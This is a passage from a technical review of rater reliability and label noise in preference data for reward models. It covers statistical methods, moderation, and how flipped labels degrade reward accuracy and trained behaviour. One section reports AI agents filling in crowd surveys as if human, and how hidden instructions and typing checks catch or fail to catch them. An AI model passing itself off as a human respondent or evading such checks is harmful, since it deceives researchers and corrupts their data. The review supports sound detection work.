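The next step is to estimate the reliabilities. X and Y picked A more often than the model predicts for any rater, so their best value is the maximum, r = 1. The best value for Z is r = 0.5, which predicts an even split whatever the scores are, so Z's labels no longer affect the scores. The second fit uses only X and Y, who picked A in 18 of 20 comparisons. P rises to 0.9 and the gap to 2.20. Another round changes nothing, so the fitting stops.

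Chen and colleagues tested Crowd-BT on 491 documents by asking 624 people which of two documents was harder to read. They collected 12,728 judgements, at most 40 from each person. Crowd-BT put 69.8% of document pairs in the right order, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The gain was small, probably because most of the raters were already good. Crowd-BT rated about half of them as perfect.

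Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, developed a version called BBQ, which uses the coin-flip model directly. At each step, BBQ estimates the chance that each label was careful and uses that as the label's weight. For a rater with an effort rate of 0.8, a label gets a weight of 0.88 if it favors an output with a predicted 90% chance of winning, and 0.44 if it favors the other output. In ordinary reward training, by contrast, a surprising label changes the scores more than an expected one.

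The researchers used BBQ to rank 28 image-compression models from comparisons by raters, most of whom made fewer than 40 each. They repeatedly drew new samples of raters and checked whether the top model was the same as in the official ranking. It was the same in 99% of samples with BBQ, 85% with Crowd-BT and 75% with a Bradley-Terry model that ignored rater quality. The overall order of the models hardly differed between the methods. Among raters who had passed screening for eyesight and display quality, all three methods found the top model at least 97% of the time, so modelling rater quality helped mainly when some raters were poor.

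Aczel and colleagues also report that raters with higher estimated quality agreed more with the final ranking. This is weak support for the method, because BBQ calculates quality from that same agreement. A better test would compare the estimates with raters' accuracy on gold pairs or their consistency on repeated pairs.

### Why raters have to overlap

These methods can compare raters only if the raters label some of the same pairs. Suppose two raters label the same clear pairs and agree on 82% of them. Under the coin-flip model, 2 × agreement − 1 equals the product of their effort rates, which here is 0.64. Both raters might have an effort rate of 0.8, or one might have a rate of 1 and the other a rate of 0.64.

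A third rater resolves this. If X and Y agree on 86% of the pairs, X and Z on 68%, and Y and Z on 66%, the products of their effort rates are 0.72, 0.36 and 0.32. The only effort rates that fit are 0.9 for X, 0.8 for Y and 0.4 for Z.

Raters don't always have to judge the same pairs. In the reading experiment, each document appeared in about 52 comparisons, so raters who never saw the same pair still judged many of the same documents. Preference datasets for chatbots often lack this overlap too, since most outputs appear in only one comparison. Even three labels per pair may not be enough if no output appears in more than one pair, because Crowd-BT can then fit any two-to-one split by giving the two outputs similar scores and leave every rater's reliability at 1. The developer needs some pairs that several raters label, or a reward model that estimates scores from similar outputs.

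Overlap cannot help if most raters share a bad habit. Suppose three raters label 100 pairs, each with a clear winner, and the longer answer is better in half of them. X and Y always choose the longer answer, while Z reads both and chooses the better one. X and Y agree with each other every time, and Z agrees with them half the time. The methods above will rate X and Y as perfectly reliable and Z, the only careful rater, as guessing.

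Chen and colleagues simulated a similar failure with 100 raters whose average reliability was 0.33, so most of them usually reported the wrong preference. Crowd-BT ordered 11% of pairs correctly when the researchers initially treated every rater as reliable, compared with 17% for the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. When they instead set each rater's starting reliability from just five gold pairs, Crowd-BT ordered 90% correctly.

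### Judging ordinary users by which model they prefer

ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers to the same question and asks which is better. Users know what they wanted to find out, but have no particular reason to choose carefully. The developer cannot easily use gold pairs, because users write their own questions. It also cannot ask users to label the same pair twice.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose generating the two answers with different models, one stronger than the other. Attentive users should prefer the stronger model's answers more often than people who click at random. If attentive users prefer the stronger model with probability μ, then under the coin-flip model a user with effort rate η chooses it with probability

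1/2 + η(μ − 1/2).

With μ = 0.74, a user with η = 0.98 would choose the stronger model about 37 times in 50, and one with η = 0.2 about 27 times. The method then alternates between two steps, as Dawid and Skene's does. It estimates each user's likely effort from the current estimated distribution of effort across users, then updates that distribution from the new estimates. Neither step requires reading the questions or answers.

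The developer has to estimate μ separately, because a fully attentive user with μ = 0.6 and a mostly careless one with μ = 1 and η = 0.2 would both choose the stronger model 60% of the time. Cai and Li suggest that experts label a few tens of pairs to estimate μ. But with 50 pairs, the estimate could easily be off by 12 points. For a user who chooses the stronger model 62% of the time, changing the estimate of μ from 0.74 to 0.62 raises the estimate of η from 0.5 to 1.0. The error matters less if the developer only ranks users. When μ is the same for everyone and each user gives the same number of labels, the ranking depends only on how often each user chose the stronger model.

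The researchers tested the method on 400 simulated users with 50 labels each. When attentive, a simulated user chose the answer that an existing reward model scored higher. Otherwise, it chose at random. The researchers then trained a chatbot on the labels, once with all users included and once without the least attentive ones. The table shows how often each trained version's answers beat those of the original chatbot.

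| Models that wrote the answers | μ | All users | After filtering | Filtering by true effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 0.5B | 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B twice | 0.50 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

Filtering helped when the two models differed in quality and made no difference when they were the same, as the formula predicts. The best share of users to remove depended on how many were careless. When most were attentive, removing 20% of users worked best.

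Real users would be harder to sort than the simulated ones, who all had the same taste. A careful reader who prefers the weaker model's plainer style would look careless, and a user who always clicks the longer answer would look attentive if the stronger model writes longer answers. Users also ask different questions, and both models may do equally well on easy ones. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or accounting for their questions when μ varies.

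### A consistent rater with a minority opinion

A developer who looks only at agreement with the majority can mistake a careful rater with minority preferences for one who answers at random. Suppose everyone agrees on half of the pairs, and on the other half most people prefer a detailed answer while a minority prefers a brief one. A careful rater from the minority and a rater who flips a coin on every pair would both agree with the majority on about 50% of the pairs. If they judged the same pairs again, the careful rater would repeat nearly every choice and the coin flipper only about half.

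Experiments with known spammers suggest that this happens in practice. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three filters on two datasets that still contained answers from people whom earlier researchers had identified as spammers. In one dataset, 19 of the 123 people who judged whether chatbot conversations were harmful were spammers. In the other, 40 of the 207 crowd workers who answered a survey about their work were spammers. The filters ranked people by their average kappa with the others, by an estimate of competence related to Dawid and Skene's method, or by a score that allows for ambiguous items.

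In the survey, no filter classified people more accurately than removing nobody. On the conversations, two filters did slightly better than removing nobody, but only when they removed fewer than 10% of people. When they removed more than about 5%, all the filters moved the average answer further from the genuine raters' average. They tended to remove people who disagreed with the others and keep spammers who didn't.

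The filters failed partly because they were built on the assumption that spammers answer at random. Most of the spammers had answer patterns much like everyone else's, and the few who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time. Someone who does this will agree with others fairly often if that answer is the most common one. The earlier researchers may have misjudged who was a spammer, and neither dataset used pairwise comparisons. Still, the result is a good reason not to remove people for low agreement alone.

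Crowd-BT can do even worse by reversing the minority rater's labels. In the three-rater example, suppose Z sincerely prefers chatbot B and picks it nine times out of ten. The first fit gives A a win rate of 19 out of 30. The best-fitting reliability for Z is then 0, so in the next fit, Z's nine votes for B count as nine votes for A. BBQ can't reverse labels, because its lowest effort rate is zero, but it would still ignore most of Z's labels.

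One remedy is to allow more than one true label per item. In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) give each group of raters its own true label for every item and judge raters against their own group. They simulated 150 raters, with a fifth in a minority group, and varied how often the two groups disagreed. The correlation between estimated and true competence was 0.81 with this method and 0.58 with a similar method that assumes one true label. However, the developer must know which groups matter, and people within a group also differ. The developer could form groups from the labels instead, but raters who all choose the longer answer might then look like a group with its own opinion.

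A cheaper remedy is to judge raters by their own consistency, as *ARTICLE* (2024) does for ratings of offensive language. A rater is inconsistent if they call one attack on an ethnic group highly offensive but a harsher attack on the same group inoffensive, whatever other people think. As with repeated pairs, raters with a steady minority view would pass, but so would raters who apply a simple rule without reading.

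What the developer does after the test matters as much as the test itself. Of the four main options, retraining does the least harm to the minority rater, as long as it teaches the instructions and not the expected answers. The developer can also ask the rater to explain a few disputed choices. A rater who says "I prefer the short one because it answers the question" has given a reason, but one who cannot say what the answers were about probably did not read them. Retraining won't help with the made-up answers that Ghafouri and colleagues describe, so in that case the developer should change the question.

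Reducing a rater's weight is less drastic than removing them, and the developer can undo it. But if the weight depends on agreement with the majority, a rater with minority views loses influence without anyone deciding to exclude them. Weights based on how consistently a rater labels repeated clear pairs avoid this problem. A single weight can also be misleading when someone is careful about some subjects and not others. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, criticises models that give each person a single reliability figure across all contexts. A developer with enough labels could lower a rater's weight only on the kinds of pairs they label carelessly.

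When a rater holds minority opinions, discarding their labels removes their past opinions from the data, and blocking them keeps out future ones as well. Discarding is reversible if the developer keeps the original data, and it can be limited to sessions when the rater was careless. Blocking also costs the rater future income, so it needs the strongest evidence, such as choosing the response on the same side hundreds of times or answering faster than anyone could read. Low agreement with other raters should never be enough to justify discarding labels or blocking a rater.

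Even if the developer keeps the minority rater, the reward model may not reflect that person's tastes. *PEBS* (2026), which estimates separate corrections for each rater, notes that pooling everyone's judgements fits the model to an average rater who may not resemble any actual person. Keeping the labels at least lets the minority affect that average.

### Whether some groups are excluded more often

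There is little direct evidence on whether quality checks remove some groups more often than others, because researchers usually describe only the people they keep. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) collected judgements of chatbot answers from people of different backgrounds. The researchers removed about a quarter of their recruits for failing attention checks, answering too fast or breaking other quality rules. They reported demographics only for the 1,095 people who remained, so readers can't tell whether the checks changed the demographic mix.

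*Evaluating Search System Explainability with Psychometrics and Crowdsourcing* (2022) cites earlier work by Difallah and colleagues, who found that selection affected few demographic characteristics of crowd workers. This is only partly reassuring, because the finding concerns who chooses to take part, not who fails the checks.

Raters with limited English may be excluded more often than others. *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons* (2021) lists limited English, poor screens and inattention among the reasons why workers might give unreliable answers. The researchers did not pay for rejected work, so workers could lose money for misunderstanding the instructions as well as for ignoring them.

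A small difference in consistency between groups can produce a large difference in exclusions. Suppose careful native speakers repeat 95% of their choices, while careful second-language readers repeat 92% because they sometimes miss a nuance. The rule that flags anyone with eight or fewer matches out of ten would wrongly flag 9% of the first group and 19% of the second. A developer who asks raters for their first language can compare how often each group fails. If one group fails more often, the developer could let its members retake the test with translated instructions before removing anyone.

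## Moderating accounts and submissions

Someone who opens ten accounts on a labelling site can get around a cap on labels per person. The accounts will also agree with each other about as often as that person repeats their own choices, so a method that judges raters by agreement may treat the accounts as ten reliable people. Preventing this takes moderation, in which people or software decide whether to admit, block or remove raters and their submissions, and when to warn raters. Moderation affects who gives labels, while statistical methods estimate how far to trust the labels a developer already has.

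A full system checks identity at sign-in, tests newcomers, monitors their work, sends suspicious cases to a human reviewer, warns or removes people, and handles appeals.

### Sign-in and entry tests

Volunteer sites tend to require little identification. Pick-a-Pic's Gmail or Discord login discourages casual repeat sign-ups, but a determined person can open several free accounts.

Paid platforms can ask for more proof of identity. CloudResearch requires a government identity document and a matching selfie before anyone can take surveys on its Connect platform. Phelim Bradley, chief executive of the crowd platform Prolific, describes "bank-grade" identity checks and more than 50 pre-screening checks. Such checks make it much harder for one person to run many accounts, but they cannot detect whether the account holder later passes the work to a relative or a chatbot.

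Many projects also screen newcomers by the share of their past work that customers approved, but this can be weak evidence. Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk) automatically approved work that customers had not rejected within 30 days (Amazon Mechanical Turk, *Closure FAQs*, 2026), so a high approval rate could include plenty of work that nobody had checked. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) admitted only people with approval rates above 98%, yet concluded that over 80% of their MTurk participants had used a language model to help write an answer.

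A short test on the task itself is more informative, and skipping it can be expensive. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of whether "they" refers to one person or several, excluded 23 of its 41 crowd workers for inattention and poor work. It paid all 41, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33. Local students cost $68.75 per 100. An entry test that identified the same 23 people in advance would have been worth up to about $52 per 100 usable examples.

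### Bans and blocked phrases on Pick-a-Pic

Kirstain and colleagues monitored Pick-a-Pic's activity logs and banned users for generating sexual or otherwise unsafe images, rushing, or running several copies of the app. The app also blocked prompts containing phrases from a list. Before training their model, the researchers filtered out banned users and prompts with listed phrases, but they acknowledged that unsafe prompts and images remained. A phrase list misses prompts that describe the same scene in other words.

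Of the three grounds for a ban, only choosing too fast is direct evidence of careless judgement. Running several copies of the app may indicate haste or an attempt to gain extra influence. Requesting an unsafe image doesn't show how carefully a person compares images, so dropping all of a banned user's labels may discard good comparisons of harmless pictures. A developer who wants to keep those labels can remove the unsafe items and judge the rest on their quality.

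Sites where the public votes between chatbots rank commercial products, so they must also guard against people with a stake in the result. They generally hide the chatbots' names until after the vote. They can also limit votes per account or internet address, check for automated traffic, and discard votes from conversations in which a chatbot revealed its name.

A limit on votes per account matters because a modest number of votes can change a close ranking. If a chatbot has won 5,000 of 10,000 votes and a supporter adds 500 more for it, its win rate rises to 52.4%, a gain of about 17 Elo points against the same opponents. With a limit of ten, the supporter would need 50 accounts. Looking for accounts that nearly always favour one company is less safe than setting a limit, because some people sincerely prefer that company's chatbots.

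### Raters who ask a chatbot

A rater can paste two answers into a chatbot and ask which is better. The label then records the chatbot's preference, which may differ from the rater's. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, GPT-5.2's preferences often differed from those of the raters.

*Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes partial use of a language model from full delegation. Partial use ranges from translating the instructions to generating the answer. In full delegation, an AI agent reads the pages and clicks through the whole study. A rater who uses a model to translate a prompt and then makes a choice has still given a preference.

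In an early measurement from July 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023) asked 168 Prolific workers to summarise medical abstracts. Using a trained classifier, they estimated that about a third of the summaries came from a language model. They then split 720 workers among nine versions of the task. Estimated use was 27.6% with no restrictions, 24.0% when workers were directly asked not to use language models, and 15.8% when that request was combined with a block on copying and pasting.

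These measures had drawbacks. Blocking pasting removes one of the best signs that a worker used a chatbot. Among summaries that the classifier judged human, those by workers who had received the direct request kept fewer of the important keywords. Asking workers afterwards whether they had used a chatbot could not replace detection, since only 11 of the 31 workers caught by the most reliable signs admitted using one.

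In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin surveyed 250 people on Prolific and MTurk about drones and privacy. They recorded keystrokes, pasting and switches between browser tabs, and concluded that fewer than 10% of people on Prolific had used a language model for a written answer. None of the 50 Prolific participants they asked to avoid AI appeared to have used it, but that could be chance, since few people used it even without being asked not to. Blocking copying and pasting on MTurk reduced the quality of the answers.

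The rates in the table differ partly because the researchers counted different things.

| Work | What counted | Prolific | MTurk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Summary that a classifier attributed to a language model | about a third | not tested |
| Xu and Malkin | Written answer with signs of a language model | under 10% | over 80% |
| Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* | Failing any of five tests for AI agents | 6% | 41% |
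| *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026) | Signs of an automated browser | 1% or less | 11–16% |

The MTurk figures come from a platform that closed permanently on 30 September 2026. None of the four studies measured preference labelling. Writing a summary is laborious, which tempts workers to use a chatbot, while choosing between two images takes seconds. Comparing two long technical answers may be closer in effort to writing a summary.

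### Automated respondents and the checks that catch them

Language models can easily answer instructed questions. The 2026 review *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* concludes that AI agents can pass nearly all conventional quality checks.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues tried 12 tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. Five tests caught more than 40% of commercial agents with simple instructions and fewer than 2% of the people:

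- typing that was unusually fast or even, had too few keystrokes, or involved pasting in ways people rarely do;
- questions that a language model can answer but few people can;
- hidden instructions to choose an unlikely option;
- hidden instructions to write an unlikely answer;
- reCAPTCHA, a service that estimates from behaviour whether a visitor is human.

Typing was the best single test of the five, which did not include the ordinary attention check. It caught all of those agents and none of the people. Flagging anyone who failed at least one of the five tests flagged 2.4% of the people, and the 6% rate on Prolific was not significantly higher. Some failures on the platforms may also have come from people who pasted text or looked up answers.

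These tests work less well once an agent's designer knows about them. One expert who knew all the tests and could practise on the survey built an agent that avoided detection, although the expert did not try to evade reCAPTCHA. The agent took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to run, while the survey paid $1. The researchers conclude that such an agent could not make money from surveys. However, preference work can pay much better. The agent cost about $17 an hour to run, and Mercor advertises average pay of $86 an hour to its contractors. A developer should therefore change the tests regularly and not assume that cost will keep agents away from expert work.

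In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) had nine AI agents complete a survey 40 times each in early 2026. Three of the agents ran on the researchers' own computer with no usage fees. Every agent failed at least one check, but no single check reliably caught them all. The agents' written answers differed from people's far more than their timing or ratings did.

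The survey in *AI Agent Prevalence*, which covered 5,200 respondents on ten platforms, suggests that careless people are a bigger problem than agents. The responses it flagged on MTurk looked more like the work of scripted bots than of language models. Differences between types of platform in the quality of human responses mattered several times more than agents did. Platforms that recruit their own participants cost more per response but were the cheapest after the researchers excluded poor work.

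Prolific funded that study and employs its lead author, Andrew Gordon. In Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Sean Westwood, a political scientist who has built a survey-taking agent, objects that outsiders cannot check the findings because Prolific has not released its detector. In testing, the detector flagged all 125 surveys completed by chatbots and none of the 124 completed by people. These results are encouraging, but the test covered only five kinds of agent.

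### When the only evidence is a click

Most of the tests above rely on typing or written answers, but a preference label may be a single click. Asking raters to explain their choice in a sentence on some pairs gives the developer typing and text to examine. Hidden instructions also work when raters only click, though a rater who uses a screen reader may hear them too.

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that needs no data from raters except their choices. The developer has a language model label the pairs, then groups them by its answer. Within a group, a rater gains credit for matching another rater on the same pair and loses credit for matching that person's answer on a different pair. Agreement that comes only from copying the model should therefore cancel out.

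Suppose the model picks the left-hand answer on every pair in a group, and a careful rater, Y, picks it on 70% of them. The table shows how three other raters would score against Y. The careful rater among the three also picks the left-hand answer on 70% of the pairs and agrees with Y on 80% of them.

| Rater | Matches Y on the same pair | Matches Y's answer on a different pair | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
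| Judges carefully | 80% | 58% | 0.22 |
| Copies the model | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The method works best when the developer's model resembles the one that raters copy. If several raters copy a different model, they may earn credit by agreeing with each other in ways the developer's model does not predict. In tests on two sets of subjective labels, people's answers were more strongly related to each other than the models' answers were, after controlling for a sample from the same model. This difference was large enough to detect simulated raters who copied or guessed on some questions, but not to detect every more elaborate strategy.

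A careful rater with unusual tastes could also score zero, because raters earn credit by agreeing with other people. A low score is therefore only a reason to look more closely at the person's work.

### Human review of OpenAI's contractors

OpenAI's Project Lily is an example of human review in a large paid project. Cox reports that its contractors read a ChatGPT user's prompt, summarise what the user wants, then rate and critique several responses. An instruction guide tells them to escalate tasks that raise safety concerns or contain personal information. The summaries and critiques give reviewers much more to examine than a click would.

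*People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) describes how other contractors check such work. The article relies on internal documents for some claims and anonymous interviews for others.

The documents forbid contractors to use AI for their work. One document for reviewers forbids reviewers to use AI detectors such as GPTZero because the tools are unreliable. Reviewers may not use Grammarly or AI translation either. The same document tells reviewers to "judge the overall pattern, not one clue" and not to tell contractors why they suspect AI, since that would make AI use easier to hide.

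The evidence about dismissals comes mainly from contractors. Two said that others had lost their jobs for using AI, and one of the contractors Cox interviewed said this happened "all the time". A contractor who admitted using AI shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited the "authenticity" of their work. It is unclear from these accounts how many people the companies dismissed, or how many of them had used AI. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, told Cox that its contracts prohibit language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one to complete a task.

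Reviewers look for signs of AI use such as repeated words, heavy use of dashes and very quick completion. Each sign also appears in honest work, so it is sensible to judge them together. If 10% of honest contractors showed each sign, a reviewer who relied on one sign would wrongly suspect 1,000 out of 10,000 honest contractors. If the signs were independent, only ten would show all three. They are not fully independent, though, because someone with a formal writing style may both repeat words and use many dashes.

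Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies and described either choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst output. Cox does not say that this happened at OpenAI. This is one person's account, but it shows that sabotage is a real risk, and deliberate reversals can distort a reward model more than random ones. Gold pairs would soon expose someone who always picked the worst output, but someone who did so only occasionally would be much harder to catch.

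### Warnings, removal and appeals

As with repeat tests, if few raters break the rules, many of the people flagged by even a good check will be innocent. Suppose 500 of 10,000 raters use a chatbot, and a review catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 2.4% of the others, the rate at which people failed Zhang, Walatka and colleagues' five tests. The review will flag 450 people who used a chatbot and 228 who did not, so a third of those flagged will be innocent. If only 100 raters used a chatbot, nearly three quarters of those flagged would be innocent.

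A developer can respond to violations in steps. A warning takes little effort and suits a first offence or an unclear rule, such as whether raters may use a translator. Pausing an account limits further damage while someone reviews the evidence. Permanent removal makes sense when one person runs many accounts or a reviewer has confirmed repeated violations.

Developers can decide whether to pay raters separately from whether to keep their labels. Xu and Malkin paid everyone, including those they suspected of using a language model. A developer who does the same can discard doubtful labels without denying pay to an honest rater suspected by mistake.

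Raters can't appeal effectively if they are told only that their work lacks authenticity, but revealing every signal behind the decision would help people evade the next check. As a compromise, the developer could show the rater the disputed submissions without revealing the signals, and have a second reviewer ask the rater to explain their choices. The developer could also offer a supervised video session in which the rater judges a few new pairs aloud. Rilla, Werner and colleagues consider live sessions the strongest form of verification, but these sessions take a lot of staff time and raise privacy concerns, so they are easier to justify for a few hundred appeals than for every rater.

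### Working conditions and label quality

For some raters, losing an account means losing their main income. Krystal Kauffman turned to MTurk in 2015 after a serious illness and relied on it as a full-time job. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026) rejects the idea that workers simply chose low pay and writes of having "no meaningful choice".

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), by the technology workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, combines a survey of 160 US data workers with 15 interviews. The median wage was $15 an hour. Two thirds of the workers spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for that time. Among those who had an estimated time for each task, more than half felt it was often too short for accurate work. And 87% said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately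 trained for. The report also covers unclear evaluation metrics and loss of access to work.

AWU-CWA and TechEquity argue that this lack of control reduces what workers can produce and makes AI systems riskier. The survey records workers' opinions and does not measure how accurately they work, so it cannot establish how much quality suffers. But the argument is plausible, and it has some support from BeaverTails, where agreement rose after the researchers split the task in two.

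Time pressure can also make honest raters look dishonest. If the estimated time for a task is too short to read the answers fully, a rater who keeps to it has to skim, and a reviewer may then treat the speed as a sign of AI use. The contractor who showed Cox the termination letter described turning to AI for "a little boost". A developer could test whether time limits are part of the problem by giving a random half of raters more time and comparing the two halves on repeat agreement, gold-pair results and rate of suspected AI use.

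## What random errors do to the learned reward

Caps, tests and moderation reduce the number of careless labels, but some still reach the training data. Random errors, which are equally likely on every pair, are the simplest to analyse. Errors that follow a pattern, such as always choosing the longer answer, can do more harm than random errors at the same rate.

### The arithmetic of random flips

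Suppose careful raters prefer output A to output B with probability P, and each label then flips with probability ε. A label for A arises either when the careful choice is A and the label stays as it is, or when the careful choice is B and the label flips. The share of labels for A is therefore

observed P = (1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P) = ε + (1 − 2ε)P.

In the coin-flip model, 1 − 2ε is the effort rate η, so this is the earlier formula for a rater who sometimes guesses. Subtracting one half from both sides gives

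observed P − 1/2 = (1 − 2ε)(P − 1/2).

Random flips bring the split of labels closer to even. As long as ε is below one half, though, the factor 1 − 2ε is positive, so the output that careful raters favour still gets more than half of the labels on average.

The score gap, which is the logarithm of P/(1 − P), shrinks as well. If P = 0.8 and ε = 0.2, the observed P is 0.68 and the gap falls from 1.39 to 0.75. Wide gaps shrink the most. When every careful rater prefers A, the true gap has no upper limit, but 20% flips limit the observed P to 0.8 and the gap to 1.39.

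Flips also make each label less informative. The number of labels needed to tell which output is ahead is roughly proportional to the variance of one label divided by the square of the lead. On a near-even pair, flips barely change the variance but multiply the lead by 1 − 2ε. The developer therefore needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, or 2.8 times as many when ε = 0.2. For a pair that splits 55–45, reducing the 95% margin of error to the size of the lead takes about 380 careful labels, or about 1,060 if 20% of labels are flipped.

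| Flip rate ε | Effort rate η | Observed P when P = 0.8 | Score gap | Labels needed on near-even pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 1.39 | 1× |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.74 | 1.05 | 1.6× |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 2.8× |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 6.3× |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 25× |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | no number is enough |

These results assume that ε is the same for every pair, that flips are independent of each other and of the outputs, and that the developer has enough labels to make sampling error negligible. Even under these assumptions, the order is sure to be preserved only for outputs that raters compare directly. Suppose raters compare B with D, A with C, and C with D. B's true score is 3 points above D's. A's is 1.39 above C's, and C's is 1.39 above D's, so A is 2.77 above D and slightly worse than B. With 20% flips, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the three comparisons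 puts B 1.22 above D and A 1.51 above D, so it wrongly ranks A above B. This happens because flips shrink a wide gap by a larger proportion than a narrow one. Most preference datasets compare each output only once, so a reward model has to rank nearly all outputs indirectly.

### Accuracy when labels flip

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, measured how flipped labels affect a reward model's accuracy on pairs outside its training data. They used four public datasets: HH-RLHF, from Anthropic's 2022 chat assistant; UltraFeedback, whose labels come from a language model; LMSYS, with votes from a chatbot arena; and SafeRLHF, which covers risky prompts. For each dataset, they flipped a random share of the labels, then trained reward models from four language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters.

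The researchers conclude that performance is unaffected until 30% to 40% of labels are flipped. The table shows how much of its best accuracy each reward model kept with 30% of labels flipped.

| Dataset | OPT 350M | TinyLlama 1B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 88.6% | 90.1% | 78.9% | 92.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 95.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| LMSYS | 94.9% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 92.4% |
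| SafeRLHF | 92.6% | 94.4% | 84.9% | 90.7% |

"Unaffected" understates these losses, because guessing is already right half the time. If a reward model keeps 90% of its 70% accuracy, it falls to 63%, and its advantage over guessing shrinks by about a third, from 20 points to 13. Llama 2 7B did much worse than that on HH-RLHF.

One reason a reward model loses only a few points of accuracy after 30% of its labels flip is that accuracy depends only weakly on the amount of data. Shen and colleagues cite an estimate from OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project that doubling the dataset raised accuracy by about 1.1 points. By the formula for near-even pairs, flipping 30% of labels is like dividing the dataset by 6.3, or halving it 2.6 times, which would lower accuracy by about 3 points. On SafeRLHF, where each doubling added 2.4 to 4.7 points, the same calculation gives a loss of 6 to 12 points.

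The reward models also became less confident as more labels were flipped, with predicted probabilities moving towards 0.5, as the arithmetic above implies. This sometimes made the probabilities more realistic. On UltraFeedback, the model trained on the original labels was overconfident, and the calibration error, which measures how far predicted probabilities are from actual frequencies, fell from 0.183 with those labels to 0.086 with 30% of them flipped.

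Noise in the test labels can hide some of the damage. If a share ε of the test labels has flipped at random, a model with true accuracy a will match ε + (1 − 2ε)a of them. With 20% of test labels flipped, a drop in true accuracy from 85% to 75% would lower measured accuracy from 71% to 65%.

### Win rates when labels flip

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how flipped labels affect the text a trained system writes. They used two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and replying helpfully in Anthropic's dialogues. For each task, they first fine-tuned T5-Large, a language model with 770 million parameters, on example responses. The fine-tuned model then wrote eight responses to each prompt, and the researchers grouped these into four pairs.

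A much larger T5 model with 11 billion parameters, trained on the datasets' existing preference labels, supplied the "correct" scores. The researchers used these scores to label the new pairs and introduced errors in one of three ways:

- *random noise* reverses each correct label with a fixed probability;
- *stochastic noise* chooses between the outputs with Bradley-Terry probabilities, and a temperature setting controls how unpredictable the choices are;
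- *Gaussian noise* adds a normally distributed error to each score and then chooses the output with the higher result.

The last two put most of their errors on close pairs. The researchers tested error rates from 5% to 50% and trained the smaller model on the labels with direct preference optimisation (DPO). They then calculated its win rate, the share of test prompts on which the 11-billion-parameter model scored the trained system's response above the original system's.

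Below an error rate of 30%, each additional 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, it lowered the win rate by 20 to 30 points. The three kinds of noise did similar harm at the same error rate. Training was still useful with 45% errors, when the win rate was above 50%. With 50% errors, the labels were worthless and training made the system worse than it was without training, with a win rate below 50%.

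The same large model labelled the pairs and judged the results, so the experiment measures how well training recovers that model's preferences, which may differ from people's.

### Why accuracy can hold up while behaviour gets worse

In both experiments the harm was moderate up to a flip rate of about 30% and grew faster after that. The emphasis differs partly because the researchers measured different things. Accuracy depends only on which output has the higher score, so halving every gap between scores would not change it, but training also depends on the size of those gaps.

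Training usually balances a high score against a penalty for moving away from the original system. Ideally, it multiplies the original odds of writing A instead of B by exp(gap/β), where gap is the difference between their scores and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the system originally writes A and B equally often, the true gap is 1.39, and β is 0.5, as in Gao and colleagues' main experiment. After training on careful labels, the system will write A 94% of the time. If 20% of the labels are flipped, the learned gap shrinks to 0.75 and the system will write A 82% of the time. The reward model scores A above B in both cases, so an accuracy test would count it as correct on this pair either way.

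A developer could compensate for uniform shrinkage by lowering β, but flips shrink wide gaps more than narrow ones. Shrinkage also explains only part of the fall in win rates. In this example, raising the flip rate from 40% to 50% reduces the share of A by 12 points, well short of the 20 to 30 points that Gao and colleagues found. Limited data probably accounts for much of the rest. At a flip rate of 40%, a near-even pair needs 25 times as many labels as it would without flips, so accidental patterns in the errors can easily outweigh the real preferences.

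Training also steers the policy toward outputs with unusually high scores, and some of these outputs score high only because the reward model overestimates them. The reward model's accuracy on ordinary pairs is a poor predictor of this problem.

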